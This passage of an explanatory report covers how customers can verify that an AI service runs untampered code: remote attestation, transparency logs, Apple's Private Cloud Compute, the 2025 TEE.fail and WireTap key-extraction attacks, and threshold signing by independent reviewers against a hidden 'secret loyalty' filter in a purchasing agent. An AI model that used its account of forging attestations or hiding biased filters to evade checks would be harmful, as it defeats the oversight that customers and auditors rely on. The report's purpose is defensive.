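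### Remote attestation, step by step

A signed manifest shows only what the operator claims to run. Remote attestation adds evidence from the hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the machine's administrator. The processor has a signing key that its manufacturer has certified.

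As the machine starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. To measure means to compute a hash and add it to a protected register R:

R_new = H(R_old, H(component))

After the firmware, the operating system, the serving program and the manifest have gone through this step, R depends on all four and on their order. If an employee adds a glove filter to the serving program, R's final value changes, and the employee can't find another component to load afterwards that would restore the approved value.

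Next, the machine creates a pair of keys inside the protected area, and the private key never leaves it. The hospital's software sends a random number r, and the hardware signs R, the new public key pk, and r:

q = Sign(R, pk, r)

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. The hospital's software verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for R in a public log of approved releases. If R is there, the software encrypts the request with pk.

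This last step ties the connection to the machine that produced the statement. Without it, an operator could show the hospital a statement from an untampered machine, then process the request on a different one. The step also keeps gateways from reading or changing the request.

The public log, usually called a transparency log, is append-only. Its operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. When the log grows, the operator can give a short proof that the new tree still contains all the old entries unchanged. The log does not prevent a bad release, but an employee who wants hospitals to accept an altered build has to publish its hash permanently, where colleagues and outsiders can ask what it is.

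### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) describes the service as combining anonymous authorization, hardware-backed attestation and public software records.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device checks that the measured software of particular servers appears in the public log, then encrypts each request for those servers. Load balancers and other data-centre equipment can't decrypt the request. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while they are running. They also have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to work on a distant machine. Apple protects the model files the same way as the code.

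The design also makes it harder to target particular users. The part of the request that the load balancer can read doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the user's IP address. A rule that applied only to 40 hospitals would have to recognize them from their prompts. This would often be possible. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that there is practically no way to remove all identifying information from the text a user sends, and a purchasing agent also needs the hospital's name, accounts and saved notes. The hospital could keep the scaffold and memory on its own machines and send only the model's input to the attested service, but that input may still identify the hospital.

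Apple promises to publish the software for every release within 90 days of adding its hash to the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. Until then, outsiders know that a release exists but may be unable to inspect it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log and examining releases, and Apple pays rewards for reported flaws, including configuration faults. Researchers might find a filter that favours one supplier this way, but by then a hospital could have signed a five-year contract.

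The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple prepared these servers between May 2025 and April 2026. Several people have to approve the checks on each server, and a program compares the server's measured software with the log. An offline system then signs a certificate for the server. Users' devices won't send anything to a server without one. EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective, but it gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services and did not examine the three outside companies that provide physical security for some of the data centres.

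Apple's service gives strong protection against a lone employee or an outside attacker, but less against Apple itself. Trail of Bits praised the design but said its guarantees to users were limited because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple makes the chips, approves the releases and writes the phone software that checks the servers. That software also sends the prompt, the choice of model and the generation settings, so an auditor looking for favouritism would have to examine the phone as well as the server.

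### The same service on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the graphics chips are from its Blackwell generation.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that an attacker could use to leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust (the keys or chips on which all later checks depend) from different companies. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not be enough to break the chain of trust. The servers keep the attested keys in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input.

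Google now houses the machines, but only Apple approves the software they run. Anyone at Apple trying to tamper with the hardware would need help from someone with access to Google's buildings, while running unapproved software would require someone at Google to defeat the attestation. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early requests may not have had all of them.

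### What trusted hardware costs

Cai and colleagues considered trusted hardware the most robust defence against a provider who secretly substitutes a model. They set up their own attested service and measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without the protections.

| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
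| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −3% |

Cai and colleagues consider the 3% loss the most relevant figure because providers usually handle many requests at once and charge by the token. That would be a small overhead compared with cryptographic proofs, which can take minutes per answer. But the 3% figure comes from a small model on a single chip. The largest models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and encrypting that traffic could add more overhead.

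A provider can offer attestation without publishing its weights. In the set-up that Cai and colleagues describe, the serving program is open for inspection and checks the hash of the weights each time it loads them, so customers can confirm that a model's name always refers to the same file. They say the main obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer attestation. Attestation also requires customers to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

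### Approved code can still be biased

Attestation shows which code a machine has loaded, but not whether that code is harmless. If the company approves a release with the glove filter in it, every machine will correctly attest to running that release. The same applies to a loyalty in the weights. The value of attestation therefore depends on whether someone competent has read the code that the hashes identify. Apple publishes compiled programs but only some of the source code, and compiled programs take much longer to understand than source code.

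The measurement may also miss settings that the program loads later. In Cai and colleagues' system, the hardware's standard measurement covered only the core of the operating system, the small set of files it starts from and its start-up options, so they had to add a program that checks the rest of the disk. Even that check would not cover a list of customers that a serving program fetches from a database an hour after it starts. If the glove rule is in that list, R does not change.

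Operators have good reasons to change some settings without restarting thousands of machines. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services that use configuration "that you can update at runtime", according to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas. Such settings may be harmless, but an auditor has to find out what each one can do. A setting that adds free text to the prompt could easily be used to favour a supplier, which would be hard to do with a limit on simultaneous requests.

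The measured program can reject any later setting whose hash is not in the manifest. Another solution is to add each new setting to R as it arrives and issue a new statement. The hospital's software then has to check R again during a long session, since a statement issued in the morning doesn't cover a filter added at noon.

The measurement also doesn't cover live tools or web search. A supplier could run its price server in a TEE to show which program produced a price, but it could still enter a false price in its database.

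### Attacks on trusted hardware in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks in which someone with physical access to a server defeated its TEE. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers obtained a signing key with less than $1,000 of equipment and used it to forge statements that Intel's own software accepted as genuine. They used a forged statement to join a cryptocurrency project's test network and received one of its secrets.

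TEE.fail, published on 28 October 2025, extended the results to newer machines with DDR5 memory. The researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, as quoted in The Hacker News (2025), attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With such keys, an attacker could run AI workloads without the protections that NVIDIA's graphics chips are supposed to provide. The outlet reported no known use of the attack outside research.

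An operator with a stolen attestation key could sign the approved value of R for a machine that runs something else. The hospital's software would find a valid signature and a value that appears in the log, and would send its request to the tampered machine. Apple's ledger would expose a key from an unregistered server, but not one stolen from a registered server.

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said it still considered physical attacks of this type out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix. Wombatech (2025) reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks. After Battering RAM, Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw.

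*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) objects that physical access is the very threat enclaves are supposed to withstand. The criticism is fair when manufacturers or cloud companies sell TEEs as protection from the machine's owner. Excluding physical attacks matters less to a hospital worried about an employee who can edit software but cannot enter the data centre. It matters most when the operator itself is under suspicion, because the operator has physical access to the machines.

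TEE.fail also weakens the argument for using two manufacturers. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as explaining that NVIDIA's protection relies on a protected virtual machine on the Intel or AMD processor, so breaking the processor's attestation breaks the graphics chip's too. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of two roots of trust. The chance of breaking both is 0.25% if the attempts are independent, but 5% if one attack defeats both. Google's Titan chip, the third root of trust in Apple's service on Google's machines, may therefore matter more than the number of manufacturers suggests.

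Some attacks need only administrator rights. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines on a server, could undermine AMD's integrity protection. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes another flaw that administrators can exploit, for which AMD has released or planned fixes. A timeline of such problems on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes a weakness, found by Google in February 2025, that allowed altered low-level processor code to load. Customers can protect themselves from repaired flaws by refusing machines with old firmware, so the manifest should state the minimum firmware version.

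### When the operator is the suspect

The principal of a secret loyalty could be a company's own leadership, the director of an international authority that runs an AI system for many countries, or one of that authority's member states. In these cases, the operator can normally write the software, approve the manifest, sign it, run the log, house the machines and supply the program customers use to check them. An operator that can do all of this can pass every check in this section while running whatever it likes.

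These powers therefore have to go to different parties.

| Task | Who could do it | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the software and propose manifests | The operator | Hide a preference in a long and complicated change |
| Approve and sign manifests | Several independent reviewers, each with a key | Approve a change that favours someone |
| Run the log | An organization with no stake in the system, with others keeping copies | Show different customers different logs |
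| House the machines | A separate data-centre company, under inspection | Extract keys from the hardware |
| Supply the checking software | Customers, or a developer they choose | Accept forged statements |

Reviewers need to see the text and code behind each hash, with enough time and skill to understand them. A reviewer who approves changes without checking them only adds delay. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that the US government organize exercises in which teams from intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' infrastructure. Such exercises could test whether the separation works in practice, though other countries would be unlikely to accept US agencies as the only testers of an international authority.

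The operator should also have no say over where customers get the reviewers' public keys. If the hospital downloads the list of keys from the operator, a dishonest operator can put its own keys on it.

### Three of five key-holders

Suppose the hospitals' software accepts a manifest only if at least three of five reviewers have signed it. The five could be an association of hospitals, an auditing firm, a university laboratory, a government institute and a consumer group. For an international authority, they could be institutes in five countries.

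There are two ways to build this. One is to split a single signing key into five shares. The key k becomes the starting value of a curve

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

with secret numbers a and b, and each reviewer receives one point on the curve. For example, with k = 7, a = 3 and b = 2, the first three reviewers receive 12, 21 and 34. Together they can recover the key:

k = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two points fit a curve with any starting value, so two reviewers learn nothing about k. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number.)

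The other way is to give each reviewer a separate key and have the hospital's software count the signatures. This is probably better here because the signatures show who approved each manifest. It also avoids assembling the whole key on one machine, where someone could copy it.

Assume that each reviewer has a 10% chance of approving a tampered manifest, because somebody has bribed, threatened or deceived them. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three of the five approve it is

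10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%

With a single reviewer it would be 10%. The benefit shrinks quickly if the operator controls some of the five.

| Keys the operator controls | Other signatures it needs | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 27.1% |
| 3 | None | 100% |

A suspected operator should therefore propose manifests but hold no key. If the operator is a company, it effectively controls any reviewer it employs, since its leadership can dismiss them. If the reviewers are states, three close allies may act as one. The rule for replacing reviewers is just as important, because an operator that can appoint successors will eventually control three keys. Any change to the list of reviewers should require the same three signatures and an entry in the log.

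The reviewers' mistakes may not be independent either. If all five read the same summary from the operator, or use the same AI model to look for suspicious code, one well-hidden change could get past all of them. In that case the probability is close to 10%, however many reviewers there are. They should use different tools and read the changes themselves.

Requiring four signatures would lower the chance of approving a tampered manifest to about 0.05%, but it would also let two reviewers block every change. If each reviewer is unreachable 10% of the time, an operator that needs four signatures at once will fail to get them 8% of the time, compared with 0.9% if it needs three.

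The same five can protect the log. Each keeps a copy and signs the current root, and hospitals accept only roots with at least three signatures. Showing two hospitals different logs would then take two groups of three signers. Any two such groups out of five share at least one member (3 + 3 − 5 = 1), who must have signed both versions. If the hospitals compare their roots, that member's two signatures are proof of dishonesty.

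### Emergency changes

Suppose a tool is leaking patients' names and the operator has to change the system within an hour. There may not be time for three reviewers to read the new code. But if any one of the five may approve an emergency change, a tampered manifest needs only one bad signature, and the chance of getting one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An exception meant for rare cases would make the scheme much weaker than a single reviewer, since a dishonest operator could declare an emergency whenever it liked.

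A safer arrangement is for three reviewers to sign several fallback manifests in advance. These could switch off a tool, restore an earlier version, or shut down the whole system. In an emergency, one reviewer could choose among them without approving any new code. These fallbacks can still be misused. Switching off the tool that looks up A's prices would help C, and an earlier version may have a security flaw that the operator knows how to exploit.

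If new code can't wait, the operator could issue a temporary manifest that expires after 72 hours unless three reviewers sign it. The operator would log it immediately and notify customers. Ten emergencies in a year would still leave the system under weaker control for 30 days, or 8% of the time, so the reviewers should limit how often the operator can use this procedure. Hospitals could also postpone large contracts while a temporary manifest is in effect.

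### The commitments of September 2026 and the laws in force

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

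Embedding an evaluator in the company or hiring an auditor does not guarantee that anyone checks the serving stack. An embedded evaluator who receives only a copy of the weights and a test server could miss every kind of tampering that happens elsewhere. To check the stack, the evaluator must read the production prompts, filters and router rules, compare them with the machines' attestations, and choose which customers' answers to examine. Even a properly conducted audit can be narrow, as with EY's work for Apple, which did not cover the integrity of the AI services.

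Current laws focus on the model. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by insiders or outsiders. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Neither law requires a company to publish or sign its system prompts, filters or router rules. Ordinary fraud and bribery laws may cover an employee who takes money from a glove supplier, but they don't require the company to keep records that would reveal it.

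The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, come closer to covering the serving stack. These systems must keep automatic logs and resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their outputs. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that buys gloves would probably not count as high-risk, and an operator that edits its own filter is not an unauthorized third party.
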